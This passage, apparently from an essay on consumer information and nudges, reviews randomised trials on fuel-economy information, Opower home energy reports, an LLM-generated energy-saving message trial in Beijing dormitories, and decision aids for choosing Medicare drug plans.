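The trials also informed only a few hundred people about fuel costs, while the cars on sale stayed the same. If every buyer in the country became better informed, carmakers might put more effort into efficiency. The increases of 5.7 and 16.2 mpg include such technical improvements, so comparing them with the trial results probably understates what full information could achieve in the long run.

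As with the state-specific appliance labels, choices can improve while the average stays the same. This could happen if long-distance drivers switched to efficient cars and occasional drivers switched to cheaper, less efficient ones. Allcott and Knittel partly tested for this by calculating fuel costs from each buyer's own mileage. They could rule out average fuel savings of more than $28 a year at the dealerships and $18 online, but these figures leave out what occasional drivers save on the purchase price.

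In the January 2017 version of their paper, Allcott and Knittel concluded that imperfect information and inattention could not significantly justify the standards. In the journal version, Allcott and Knittel (2019) limited this conclusion to the kinds of imperfect information and inattention that their experiments addressed.

That narrower claim is well supported. The sessions made people think about fuel costs and did the arithmetic for them, so they should have helped anyone who had overlooked those costs or found the calculation too hard. If buyers do make large mistakes about fuel, something else must cause them, and a label or website is unlikely to succeed where a personal session failed. The government may also have overestimated the promised savings by leaving some production costs or losses in performance out of its engineering models.

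The samples are a further limitation. Only 22% of the dealership customers who completed the first survey also completed the second, and two thirds of dealership buyers chose a Ford. The online group was much richer than typical new-car buyers and drove less, so its members had less reason to care about fuel costs. Reweighting can adjust for income and mileage but not for unmeasured traits. The panel company was also told to assign people at random but instead used an algorithm that depended on when they arrived, which Allcott and Knittel adjusted for afterwards. In both experiments, the treatment and control groups lost similar shares of people, so dropouts probably do not explain the lack of an effect.

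The Ford-MIT Alliance funded the research, and Ford's head office introduced the researchers to the dealerships. Ford has an obvious interest in evidence that fuel economy standards are too strict. Allcott and Knittel state that the company had no control over the data, analysis or conclusions, and they published their analysis code. The online experiment, which did not recruit through Ford's dealerships, gave the more precise null result.

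### The pollution case

The model so far covers only costs that fall on the buyer. As with electricity, harm to other people is a separate reason to intervene, and it would remain even if Q were zero. The regulator would add the harm per unit of fuel use to the credit price, whatever the value of b.

One online group received information about climate damage as well as fuel costs. Its members bought slightly less efficient cars than the control group, a result that Allcott and Knittel say needs replication. The result may well be due to chance, because the group received one of four versions of the treatment, whose effects did not differ reliably from one another. It provides no evidence that telling buyers about climate damage leads them to take it into account.

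On the 2012 figures, the government's case depended heavily on private savings. Benefits to other people came to $61 billion, about half the $125 billion cost, so lower pollution and better energy security alone would not have justified standards that strict. Those benefits might have justified weaker standards, since the cheapest improvements tend to come first, but that depends heavily on the value given to climate damage.

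The law does not require regulators to show that buyers are mistaken. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025) explains that the agency must set the highest feasible standard after considering technology, economic practicability, other government rules and the country's need to conserve energy. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) cites an NHTSA estimate that the new rule will increase fuel consumption by more than 121 billion gallons through 2050.

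## Home energy reports, and a version written by AI

Households decide how much electricity to use many times a day, far more often than they buy a car. A home energy report is a regular letter or email that aims to influence those daily decisions by comparing a household's energy use with that of similar homes and suggesting ways to use less. American electricity and gas utilities send these reports mainly because state rules require them to reduce their customers' energy use. Opower, now part of Oracle, designed the best-known version, which reached 6.2 million American households in 2012.

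Opower's programmes provide unusually good evidence because the company mails reports to households that haven't asked for them. It can therefore leave out a random group and compare their meter readings with the recipients'.

### What a report contains

Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, reproduce a typical home energy report. The first page has a bar chart comparing the household's recent use with that of 100 neighbours in similar houses. The second page shows how the household's use has changed, for example since the previous year, and gives a few tips. Opower picks the tips from a large library and tailors some to the household, so a home that uses a lot of electricity in summer is more likely to get advice about efficient air conditioners. A new report arrives every month or every few months. At the three utilities Allcott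 and Rogers studied, only about 2% of recipients opted out.

These parts may change behaviour for different reasons. The household's own figures are simply information. The comparison with neighbours is also information, but it can make people feel guilty or competitive. The tips are recommendations. Each letter brings new figures and tips, and may also work as a reminder to save energy.

The trials compared households that received all of this with households that received none of it, so they show the effect of the whole package but not how much of it comes from the facts. A small experiment suggests that presentation matters too. *Home Energy Reports and Beyond* (Sussman, Johnson and Bradley-Wright, 2026), a review for the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), describes a 100-day study of 118 households. Some saw their electricity use compared with their neighbours'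 in pounds of air pollution, and others saw the same comparison in dollars. The pollution group saved 8% to 10% relative to a control group, more than the dollar group did. The facts about electricity use cannot explain that difference, although such a small sample could easily exaggerate it.

### The size of the saving

The main results come from twelve utilities whose programmes began before the end of 2009. Opower randomly assigned 588,446 households either to receive reports or to a control group. J-PAL's *Opower*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, puts the average reduction in electricity use at 2.0%. The reports reduced use at all twelve utilities, but only by 1.4% to 3.3%. Households that had used a lot of electricity beforehand made larger cuts.

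At two of the utilities, Opower also randomly assigned recipients to monthly or quarterly letters. The monthly group received three times as many letters and reduced its energy use by half a percentage point more than the quarterly group, a difference equal to a quarter of the average effect.

The 2.0% saving came to 0.62 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, about what an old 60-watt light bulb uses in ten hours, or about 226 kWh a year. One of the three utilities that Allcott and Rogers studied charged 10 to 11 cents per kWh, which would make the saving about $23 to $25 a year. The other two charged 8 to 18 cents, depending on the season and on how much a household used, which would make it about $18 to $41. Sussman and colleagues cite Opower's own estimate for California of $7 to $29 a year.

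Even $23 is about ten times the yearly saving from state-specific labels in Davis and Metcalf's survey, although that saving was for a single air conditioner rather than a whole electricity bill. The $23 is also an average across some households that cut back a lot and many that do not cut back at all, so most recipients would see little change in their bills.

### When the letters stop

The savings should continue between letters if the reports work by teaching people facts, but fade until the next letter if they work as reminders. Allcott and Rogers could check this at a utility in the Northwest whose meters recorded electricity use every day.

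The first few reports worked like reminders. Within about ten days of the first one, recipients were using 0.3 to 0.4 kWh a day less. Recipients who got quarterly reports had lost about half of that saving two months later, then cut their use again when the second report arrived. After the fourth report, the immediate drop in use after each new one was less than a fifth as large as before. But the total saving kept growing, which suggests that people had made some lasting changes.

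After about two years, Opower stopped sending reports to a random subset of recipients at three utilities. The table shows savings relative to households that never received reports.

| Average electricity saving, kWh a day | Upper Midwest | Northwest | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of reports | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Second year, until some reports stopped | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Next two to three years, reports stopped | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
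| Next two to three years, reports continued | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.01 |

Households that stopped receiving letters still saved about 0.6 kWh a day, or 2% of their electricity. Their savings shrank by 10% to 20% a year, four to eight times more slowly than savings decayed between the first few letters. Households that kept receiving letters saved 50% to 60% more than those that had stopped, so after two years people were still responding to the reports and still had more to learn from them.

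This persistence affects whether a programme is worth its cost. Regulators had usually assumed that savings end when the letters do. On that assumption, Allcott and Rogers would have predicted electricity savings of $41 to $63 per household over the four to five years of the study, but they measured $100 to $149. They calculate that the best schedule, with frequent reports at first and less frequent ones later, would make a programme more than three times as cost-effective as a single report.

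### Habits or equipment

A household might keep saving energy because it has formed a habit, such as turning off lights, or installed something, such as efficient bulbs. Allcott and Rogers found little sign of new equipment. At one utility, 48 of every 1,000 recipients used its rebates and loans for efficient appliances, insulation and similar improvements, compared with 44 of every 1,000 control households. This difference could explain less than 2% of the savings. But rebate records don't include small purchases such as a light bulb or draught strip bought at a hardware shop.

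*Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) found a way to include these small purchases. People who move take their habits with them but leave much of the equipment behind, and Opower stopped sending reports to a home once the original residents left. Any saving that continues under the next residents should therefore come from the home itself.

The researchers used data from 38 Opower trials and 139,908 homes whose residents moved out. Homes that received reports used 2.1% less electricity than control homes before the move and 1.1% less after it. About 52% of the saving therefore stayed with the home (95% confidence interval roughly 26% to 78%).

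This calculation assumes that the reports did not influence who moved in. If the reports led to improvements that attracted unusually frugal buyers, Brandon and colleagues would be attributing savings from the buyers' habits to the equipment. They consider this unlikely because buyers would hardly notice a strip of draught-proofing and rarely see the previous residents' bills. The calculation could also understate the equipment's effect if people took their new light bulbs with them when they moved.

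Differences between homes support the equipment explanation. No detectable saving remained after the move in rented homes, where tenants can change little and may leave before a purchase pays for itself. A larger share of the saving remained in homes with electric heating, where draught-proofing lowers the electricity bill. Almost no saving remained in homes that had received three or fewer reports, so people seem to buy equipment only after several reports.

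Brandon and colleagues reviewed studies in which people learned how they compared with others. A year after the comparisons stopped, about 65% of the effect on energy and water use remained, but only 4% of the effect on things like voting, charitable giving and paying taxes. This could be because an efficient bulb keeps saving energy once a household installs it, while people have to decide to vote at every election.

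Evaluations usually compare the energy saved with the cost of running the programme and leave out what households spend on equipment. Including that spending would reduce the net benefits by about 14% to 56%. This range relies on costs from other studies, because the researchers did not know what these households had bought.

### Why later programmes saved less

The 2.0% saving at twelve utilities may not hold elsewhere. By February 2013, Opower's reports had been tested in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101, adjusting for differences in income, housing and electricity use. The prediction was too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. In a national programme, that error would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity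 at retail prices.

The early trials correctly measured the reports' effect on the customers in them, but those customers were unusually responsive. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the reports, and people there responded more strongly. Many utilities started with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut, and added other customers later. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later and saw smaller effects, perhaps because their customers took less notice of them.

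One of the studies that inspired Opower fits the same pattern. Researchers hung neighbour comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, and the effects were three to six times as large as in Opower's first ten programmes.

Allcott calls this problem site selection bias. More trials do not remove it if the places that run them are still unusual, and Allcott doubted that even 111 trials could give an unbiased prediction for the whole country.

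The same problem affects the question of whether the reports still work. Sussman and colleagues conclude that the reports change behaviour at roughly the same rate as when utilities first introduced them, but the figures they cite are lower than the early figures.

| Evidence | Typical electricity saving | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve utilities, programmes begun by 2009 | 2.0% (mean) | 1.4% to 3.3% |
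| ACEEE review of 31 programmes up to 2015 | 1.6% (median) | 0.5% to 5.2% |
| Consultancy's review of 111 evaluations, 2018–2022 | 1.16% (weighted mean) | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| 13 newer evaluations | not given | 0.31% to 2.29% |

These rows use different kinds of average and cover different customers, so they do not prove that the reports have become less effective. Sussman and colleagues attribute the smallest recent savings to programmes in their first year or two, when savings are still growing. Site selection could explain much of the remaining gap, since subtracting the error Allcott estimated from the early figure of 2.0% gives about 1.3% to 1.6%. Households may also have less to save on lighting now that LED bulbs are common.

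There is better evidence that the effect lasts for people who keep receiving reports. In a programme in Puget Sound, Washington, customers who joined in 2008 were still using 1.3% less electricity than their control group when evaluators checked in 2022.

ACEEE campaigns for energy efficiency, and Opower and other companies that produce home energy reports helped fund this review. Staff from some of these companies also reviewed the text. The savings figures come from outside evaluations that mostly used randomised control groups, so I would worry less about them than about the claim that savings have stayed the same.

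New York limits spending on the reports because it prefers longer-lasting measures such as insulation, and Florida does not let utilities run them as efficiency programmes. New York's regulators have also suggested that recipients might have saved the energy anyway. Comparing recipients with a randomised control group addresses that objection, because the control group would also make any savings that happen without the reports.

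### What recipients would pay

A household that saves $20 by sitting in a colder room gains less than $20, because it loses some comfort. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, tried to account for such losses by measuring how much recipients would pay for more reports.

J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States* describes the trial, which involved 19,929 gas customers of a utility in New York State. About half received up to four reports during the winter of 2014–15. The last report came with a survey that offered choices such as a $10 cheque or a $9 cheque plus four more reports the next winter. Anyone who preferred the second option valued the reports at $1 or more. The utility then sent people cheques and reports according to their answers. Since they had already received reports for a winter, their answers should reflect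 effort, discomfort and guilt as well as money saved.

On average, households would pay $2.80 for a second year of reports. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34% preferred not to receive them even for free. When people read a reminder in the survey that the reports compared them with their neighbours, the average fell by $0.69. Heavy energy users were more likely to report feeling pressured or guilty.

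Allcott and Kessler estimate that each household receiving reports bore about $2.10 in costs, counting money, time, comfort and unpleasant feelings, and that the overall gain to society was $0.77 per household. Leaving out those costs would have made the gain appear to be about $2.87, or 3.7 times as large. They calculate that evaluations of all such programmes might have overstated the gains by $620 million in total. That figure is rough because it extends results from one gas utility to many programmes, most of which also cover electricity. They also estimate that sending reports only to the households that would benefit most would double the gains.

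### A language model writes the tips

Opower can choose which tips to send a household, but only from a prepared list. An LLM can write a new suggestion for each person every week. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

They recruited 233 students, with no more than one from any room, and recorded their electricity and hot water use for four weeks. From December 2024 to January 2025, they then sent each student one message a week for five weeks through the messaging app WeChat. They randomly assigned the students to three groups:

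- The text group got a link to a written summary of their use, recent trends and a comparison with similar students.
- The image group got the same summary as a picture in the chat.
- The AI group got the picture and a personal suggestion, with an everyday scene showing how to follow it and an estimate of the saving in familiar terms.

To produce the AI group's messages, the software first analysed each student's recent use and updated a profile containing their survey answers, past suggestions and any comments they had sent. A Chinese model, GLM-4-Plus, then searched for suitable advice in a library of conservation tips that the researchers had built from 3,219 public documents. The system also generated new ideas, and chose among all the candidates by how practical, relevant and effective they seemed. OpenAI's o1 models wrote the final text. A message might suggest a slightly shorter shower,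 describe how that would fit into the student's routine, and estimate the monthly saving. A researcher checked every suggestion for safety before it went out but did not edit it.

| | Text group | Image group | AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students assigned | 77 | 78 | 78 |
| Fall in electricity use from baseline | 14.1% | 16.0% | 32.4% |
| Electricity per room per day | 2.58 kWh | 2.53 kWh | 2.03 kWh |
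| Fall in hot water use from baseline | 4.3% | 11.5% | 14.1% |
| Hot water per person per day | 34.7 litres | 32.1 litres | 31.1 litres |

The AI group used 0.56 kWh less electricity a day than the text group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014), and 0.49 kWh less than the image group (p = 0.023). It used 3.6 litres less hot water a day than the text group, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.087), and only 1 litre less than the image group. Li and colleagues suggest that the hot water result was weaker because people find it harder to give up a comfortable shower than to turn off a light.

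The 18-point advantage in the Beijing dormitories and Opower's 2% represent similar amounts of electricity, 0.56 kWh a day per room and 0.62 per American home. The percentages differ so much because the rooms used only about 3 kWh a day to begin with, a tenth of what the American homes used. The comparison groups also differed, since Opower's control group received nothing, while the text group in Beijing received weekly feedback.

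Every student received some kind of message, so the trial cannot show whether feedback alone saved any energy. The 14.1% and 16.0% reductions could partly reflect colder weather or changes in the students' timetables. The comparison between groups avoids this problem, since those changes affected everyone.

A more important limitation is that no group received ordinary tips. The text and image groups got figures and comparisons but no advice, whereas standard home energy reports also include advice. The trial therefore shows the benefit of adding personal suggestions to feedback, but a printed list of good tips might have achieved some of that benefit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of weekly updates from that of richer or more novel messages.

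They attribute this to the AI doing some of the planning for students. The feedback showed students how much energy they used, but they still had to work out which appliance to turn off and when. The explanation is plausible, and the AI group's messages did contain far more about planning and specific appliances. About 70% of the AI group opened at least one report and replied at least once, compared with 57% to 58% of the other groups.

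*Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey experiment by the same team, with 1,515 students. Adding AI suggestions to usage feedback raised students' stated intention to save energy and water from 3.79 to 3.93 on a five-point scale. The students who saw the suggestions ranked them as the least important part of the message. The dormitory trial is much stronger evidence because it recorded what students used.

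### How far to trust the Beijing result

The trial lasted only five weeks. In the first week, the AI group saved about 8 percentage points more electricity than the text group, and from the second week onwards the cumulative average difference stayed close to 18 points. This is encouraging, but Opower's recipients were also still reacting strongly to each new letter at this stage. The researchers did not collect meter readings after the messages stopped. A survey three months later found little sign that students had returned to their old behaviour, but it relied on their own accounts. Students in dormitories also have few chances to install efficient equipment, so any lasting saving would depend mostly on their habits, as it seems to in American rented homes.

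The electricity analysis included only 169 of the 233 students. Li and colleagues left out anyone with more than 40% of their daily entries missing or invalid. They applied this rule without knowing which group each student was in, and the groups lost similar shares of students, so serious distortion is less likely. The AI messages could still have affected which kinds of students kept reporting. Entries could also be ruled invalid for an extreme change from week to week, which might occur when a student suddenly began to save electricity. The electricity result did hold up in a statistical test for selective dropout.

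Students looked up their meter readings and shower bills and typed them into the chatbot every day. Fewer than 1% of the electricity entries that the researchers could check against weekly totals looked wrong, and in a pilot study, typed values did not differ systematically from screenshots. But the researchers did not routinely collect screenshots in the main trial, so students who wanted to please the chatbot could have understated their use.

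I think the daily meter readings are a bigger concern than cheating, because looking up a reading every day is a strong reminder to save electricity. All three groups did this, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but AI suggestions might do less for people who never look at their meters.

The participants were paid volunteers from one university, some of them recruited through other participants, and the trial ran in a single winter. The predicted benefit of the AI messages was larger for students with stronger environmental attitudes and more money to live on. Allcott found that richer and more environmentally minded areas also responded more strongly to Opower's reports, and that early trials overstated the effects seen later. The Beijing result is also imprecise, since its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.0 kWh a day for the difference between the AI and text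 groups. I expect a larger trial with more typical households would find a smaller percentage saving.

Five rounds of messages cost about $8 per student in model fees, while the electricity and hot water saved were worth about $2. The computing used at most 0.3 kWh per student, compared with about 20 kWh saved. Model prices have fallen quickly since then, so the fees are unlikely to remain an obstacle. Checking the messages could be harder to scale. A researcher reviewed about 390 sets of suggestions for 78 students, and a utility might have a million customers.

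## Help with choosing a Medicare drug plan

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. Since 2006 it has offered prescription drug cover, known as Part D, through plans that private insurers design and sell. Members can switch plans during a few weeks at the end of each year. The cheapest plan depends on the buyer, as with air conditioners, but the calculation is harder and a poor choice can cost hundreds of dollars a year.

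Under the standard plan for 2007, which Kling and colleagues describe, someone who needed $3,000 of drugs paid the first $265, a quarter of the next $2,135, and all of the remaining $600, for a total of about $1,399 plus the premium. The last $600 fell into a gap in coverage called the "doughnut hole", which ended only when the person had spent $3,850.

Insurers could depart from this design if their cover was at least as generous on average. Some removed the deductible, the initial amount that members paid in full, and others covered some drugs in the gap. Each insurer also decided which drugs to cover. In Wisconsin, where Kling and colleagues ran their trial, people could choose from 54 plans. Among the basic plans, one was the cheapest for about half of the participants, and fourteen others were each the cheapest for at least one of the rest.

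Medicare runs a free website, the Plan Finder, because people can't work out what a plan will cost them over a year from premiums alone. The site estimates that cost for every available plan from a list of the drugs a person takes.

### A letter with the calculation done

In November 2006, Kling and colleagues surveyed patients of the University of Wisconsin's hospital system about their drugs and current plans. They entered each person's drugs into the Plan Finder, randomly split the participants into two groups, and wrote to everyone in December, before the deadline for switching plans.

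The intervention group's letter showed the predicted cost of the person's current plan, the name and cost of the cheapest plan, the saving from switching to it, and the deadline. It came with a printout of the costs of all the other plans. The comparison group's letter gave the address of the Plan Finder website. Both groups also received a booklet explaining how to use the site.

Among the 406 people who completed the next survey, 28% of the intervention group had switched plans, compared with 17% of the comparison group. Adjusting for differences between the groups reduces the effect to 9.8 percentage points. The letter lowered predicted costs by an average of $103 a year, or about 5%, across all recipients.

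The participants' existing plans would have cost them about $2,120 on average in 2007, and the cheapest plans about $1,590, so the letter achieved roughly a fifth of the possible saving. If all of that saving came from the extra people who switched, they saved about $1,050 each, twice the average amount available. The letter may have mainly prompted people with a lot to gain to switch, or it may also have led people who would have switched anyway to pick cheaper plans.

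The letter was partly a recommendation, because it singled out one plan by name. In the intervention group, 9% moved to their cheapest plan, against 2% in the comparison group. More of the intervention group also moved to other plans (20% against 15%), but that difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore cannot show how well the printout of costs would have worked without the named plan.

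The savings are predictions that assume people kept taking the same drugs. When Kling and colleagues recalculated costs from the drugs people took during 2007, the intervention group paid $137 less on average, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero savings. Individual predictions were often wrong, and one person in ten faced costs at least $1,872 higher than predicted.

A cheaper plan can be worse. People with more generous plans seem to have saved mainly by moving to basic ones. Kling and colleagues found no sign that the letter led people to take on more financial risk, and no clear change in their satisfaction with their plans. However, the trial was too small to detect a slight fall in quality. The intervention group was no more likely than the comparison group to switch again a year later, so the researchers saw no sign of widespread regret.

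### Why people did not use the free help

Anyone could have got the figures in the letter from Medicare's website or helpline. To check how easy this was, Kling and colleagues had a research assistant call the helpline 12 times, posing as a member's relative. The staff consistently entered the drugs, identified a low-cost plan and offered to enrol the caller. Yet in a national survey of 348 Part D members, only 18% had looked at a personalised comparison of plans.

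This is comparison friction. The trial measures its effect because the main difference between the groups was whether people received the figures in the post or had to look them up. In this sample, sending people the figures increased switching by about 10 percentage points and saved about $100 a year.

Rational inattention could explain some of the friction, but getting help took so little effort that the effect would have to be strong. Suppose a woman thinks another plan is equally likely to save her $400 or cost her $600 more. Switching without checking would lose her $100 on average. If she calls the helpline first, she will switch only if the plan would save her money, so the phone call is worth $200 on average. People who don't call may underestimate how much plans differ, or may not know that the helpline will do the calculation for them.

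The comparison group spent an average of three hours choosing a plan, so lack of effort is not the whole explanation either. In the national survey, people relied most on mailings from insurers and Medicare, which did not show what a plan would cost them personally. When actors visited 88 pharmacies in the Boston area, 69 provided printed material, but only a handful offered personal help. In separate tests, Kling and colleagues found that this kind of printed material was not enough for people to understand the costs, even in very simple cases.

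The letter did not make switching easier, since recipients still had to phone the new plan or Medicare. The extra people who switched evidently thought the saving was worth a call. They had therefore been held back by the difficulty of comparing plans, rather than by knowing about cheaper ones and finding it too much trouble to switch.

People might also have preferred their existing plans for reasons other than cost. To test this, Kling and colleagues later showed participants pairs of plan descriptions with the names removed. Among comparison-group members who had not chosen the cheapest plan, 63% did not pick their own plan over the cheapest one. Many of them had probably never considered the cheaper plan and rejected it. But removing the names also hid the brand, which some people may reasonably value. In the main trial, customers of the largest insurers responded less to the letter.

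The participants were unusual in some ways. About half were college graduates, many were dissatisfied with their plans, and even the comparison group switched more than twice as often as Part D members nationally. The letter still saved people without a degree an estimated $129 and people who were satisfied with their plans an estimated $74.

### Adding an expert score

Ten years later, the trial that SIEPR describes more clearly separated cost information from a recommendation. In *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) tested software that imported people's prescriptions from their medical records and estimated what each of 22 Californian plans would cost them. The results below are from the working paper's June 2020 revision. The journal version, *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (2024), also concludes that the software changed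 people's choices.

The participants were patients of the Palo Alto Medical Foundation, a large group of doctors in California. Bundorf and colleagues randomly assigned 1,185 of them to three groups:

- The control group saw a reminder about the enrolment period and links to public sources of help, including the Plan Finder.
- The information group saw each plan's estimated total cost and its official quality rating, from one to five stars.
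- The expert group saw the same facts and a score out of 100 for each plan, with the top three labelled "Plans recommended for you".

The software calculated the score from the estimated cost and the star rating, so the expert group received no additional facts about the plans. The table shows results by assigned group for everyone who answered the final survey, whether or not they opened the software.

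| | Control group | Effect of information | Effect of information and expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plans | 28% | +1 percentage point (not significant) | +8 percentage points |
| Very satisfied with the process of choosing | 39% | +6 percentage points (not significant) | +8 percentage points |
| Change in expected cost for 2017 | −$112 | About half the expert group's extra saving (not significant) | A further −$94 |

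About 81% of the expert group logged in to the software. If the offer had no effect on people who never logged in, it raised switching among those who did by 8 ÷ 0.81, or about 10 percentage points. Bundorf and colleagues report this as a 36% increase over the control group's switching rate of 28%.

People who were given the expert score still did some of their own thinking. This expert group used the software more intensively than the information group and was 8 percentage points more likely than the control group to spend over an hour choosing. It is unclear whether the score steered people to the recommended plans. People given either version of the software were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to choose one of the three top-scoring plans, but these differences could be due to chance.

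The evidence that the score added something is only suggestive. Switching rates in the expert and information groups differed by 7 percentage points, which is significant only at the 10% level. With roughly 300 survey responses per group, the trial could also have missed a moderate effect of information alone. The software sorted the information group's plans by the hidden score, so this group received some guidance too. The comparison may therefore understate what a recommendation adds to an unsorted list.

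Kling and colleagues' letter may have done better than the information-only software because it stated the saving and named a plan. It also reached everyone at home, while the software required people to log in. The control groups differed too, since many participants in the California software trial were already thinking of switching, so information could change fewer decisions.

### Learning the facts and learning what to value

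Bundorf and colleagues use the two versions of the software to distinguish between two effects of advice. "Learning" is a change in what people believe about a plan, such as its cost. "Interpretation" is a change in how much they think each feature should matter. In simplified notation, with two features, a person compares plans by their value

V = β₁ × cost + β₂ × stars

where β₁ is negative because people dislike paying more. Information about a plan corrects the cost and the star rating. A score also implies values for β₁ and β₂, and so a dollar value for an extra star.

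If a three-star plan costs $900 a year and a four-star plan costs $1,300, the extra star is worth the additional $400 to someone who values it at $740 but not to someone who values it at $300. Both people can know all the facts and still choose differently, so a score that ranks the cheaper plan first suits only the second person.

If people already knew all the facts, the information group should have chosen the same way as the control group. If they were also sure how to weigh the facts, adding the score should have made no further difference. Bundorf and colleagues estimated the weights implied by each group's choices and rejected both possibilities. The information group behaved as though an extra star was worth about $740. The expert group gave stars considerably less weight relative to cost, and also gave less weight to insurers' brands.

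These estimates assume that a recommendation changes people's weights. People might instead have used the label "recommended" as a shortcut, without changing how much they valued a star. Either way, the designer's judgement influenced the choice, and the designer may not know what is best for the user. When Bundorf and colleagues simulated choices using each group's weights, all three predictions matched the expert's top plan for only 24% of people.

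Learning the weights from other customers' choices would not solve this problem. If similar people tend to overpay for a familiar brand, software that recommends what they bought will repeat the mistake. A seller could also design a score to promote its most profitable plan. The Californian software was not designed to do this, so the trial did not test whether people would notice such a bias.

### Who used the software

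Comparing users of the expert version with non-users would suggest it raised plan switching by 17 percentage points. In the randomised comparison, the estimated effect on users was 10 points. The other 7 points reflect differences between people who choose to use such software and people who don't.

The control group provides more direct evidence. Its members had to log in to the study website to learn that they would not get the software. Those who logged in were 21 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who did not. The reminder they saw on the website may have contributed, but generic reminders usually have little effect, so most of the difference is probably because the people who logged in were already more likely to switch.

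Patients also selected themselves into the trial. Bundorf and colleagues invited 29,451 patients, offering a $50 gift certificate, and 4% enrolled. Of those who enrolled, 96% had used the medical group's online records in the previous three years, compared with 69% of everyone invited. Those who enrolled were also younger, healthier and more likely to be white.

Bundorf and colleagues then used machine learning to identify characteristics, such as age, that were associated with larger effects in the trial, and to predict how much each invited patient would have responded to the software. The predicted effect on switching was 3 to 4 percentage points larger among people who did not enrol than among those who did. Predicted effects were also larger for older people, women, non-white patients and people who rarely used online records.

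This suggests that an optional tool tends not to reach the people it would influence most, but the evidence is weaker than the headline finding implies. The trial was too small to establish that the effects differed between people. The predictions for people who never went online came from a sample in which almost everyone had. The medical records did not show who had a Part D plan, so some people who ignored the invitation may have had no reason to accept it.

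The people who respond most to advice are also not necessarily those with the most to gain. When Bundorf and colleagues ranked people by how much the top-scoring plan could save them, those with large potential savings were about as likely to enrol as everyone else. An efficient voluntary service would have attracted them at a higher rate.

SIEPR estimates that a broad rollout could save up to $680 million, but to achieve this the software would have to reach and persuade many people unlike the volunteers in Palo Alto. Polyakova warns in a Stanford GSB article (2019) that people with lower incomes and less experience with such tools might behave completely differently.

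### Brokers with an AI tool

One way to reach people who will not use software themselves is to give it to someone who advises them. *Managing Intelligence* (Gruber, Handel and colleagues, 2020) studied a private Medicare exchange where brokers help retirees choose plans by phone. It looked at Medicare Advantage plans that include drug cover. These private plans replace standard Medicare and also cover hospital and doctors' bills. Customers had an average of about 12 to choose from.

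In 2015, before most brokers used the tool, the average customer chose a plan expected to cost $1,260 a year more than the cheapest available plan, a difference of about 30% of total costs. Some of the excess may have bought a better choice of doctors or more financial protection. But customers chose as if a dollar of premium mattered about 6.5 times as much as a dollar of expected medical bills. With those weights, a customer would choose a plan with a $200 lower premium even if it added $1,000 to their expected bills, leaving them $800 worse off.

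By the 2017 enrolment period, the exchange had built the tool, made by Picwell, into its brokers' software. The tool took the customer's age, sex, location and drugs, and predicted their medical spending using a machine-learning model that Picwell had trained on the insurance claims of about 1.2 million people. It then applied each plan's rules to estimate the total cost, and gave the plan a score out of 100 and a green, yellow or red rating. The brokers received both information and a recommendation, which they could overrule.

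| | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess cost over the cheapest plan | $1,261 | $895 |
| Customers who chose the cheapest plan | 9.8% | 18.0% |
| Customers within $500 of the cheapest plan | 24.2% | 47.4% |
| Weight on premiums relative to expected medical bills | About 6.5 to 1 | About 1 to 1 |
| Average call | 59 minutes | 48 minutes |

Some of the $365 fall in excess cost could have come from changes in the plans on offer. To remove this effect, Gruber and colleagues simulated which 2017 plans customers would have chosen if they and their brokers had still weighed plans as they did in 2015. The actual choices were on average $278 cheaper than the simulated ones, which is the paper's main estimate of the tool's effect.

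The exchange assigned customers to brokers effectively at random. Gruber and colleagues checked this and found that the customers of good and bad brokers were similar in age, sex and number of drugs taken. A difference in results between two brokers is therefore unlikely to come from their customers. But the exchange did not randomly choose which brokers got the tool, so the $278 estimate depends on comparing 2015 with 2017. Only 305 brokers worked in both years, and they received training along with the software. The estimate would also include the effect of anything else that changed how brokers gave advice.

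The random assignment is more useful for showing which brokers the tool helped. Gruber and colleagues ranked brokers by their customers' excess costs in 2015. Customers of the best fifth paid an average of $893 more than necessary, and those of the worst fifth $1,734. With the tool, excess costs fell by about $354 per customer for the worst fifth and hardly changed for the best fifth. Some brokers may have ranked badly only because they were unlucky in 2015, and would have improved without the tool. But if luck explained the pattern, the best brokers should also have looked noticeably worse in 2017. The pattern also held among brokers with many customers, whose averages are less affected by chance.

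Brokers do not seem to have followed the tool blindly. The tool did not account for the range of doctors each plan covered, yet this range affected choices at least as much in 2017 as in 2015. Kaiser Permanente, an insurer that runs its own hospitals and employs its own doctors, also remained popular when choosing it meant giving up a moderate saving, but far fewer people chose it when they would lose more than $1,000. Good advice would produce this pattern, because a preference for Kaiser's care could easily be worth $500 to someone but is less likely to be worth $1,600.

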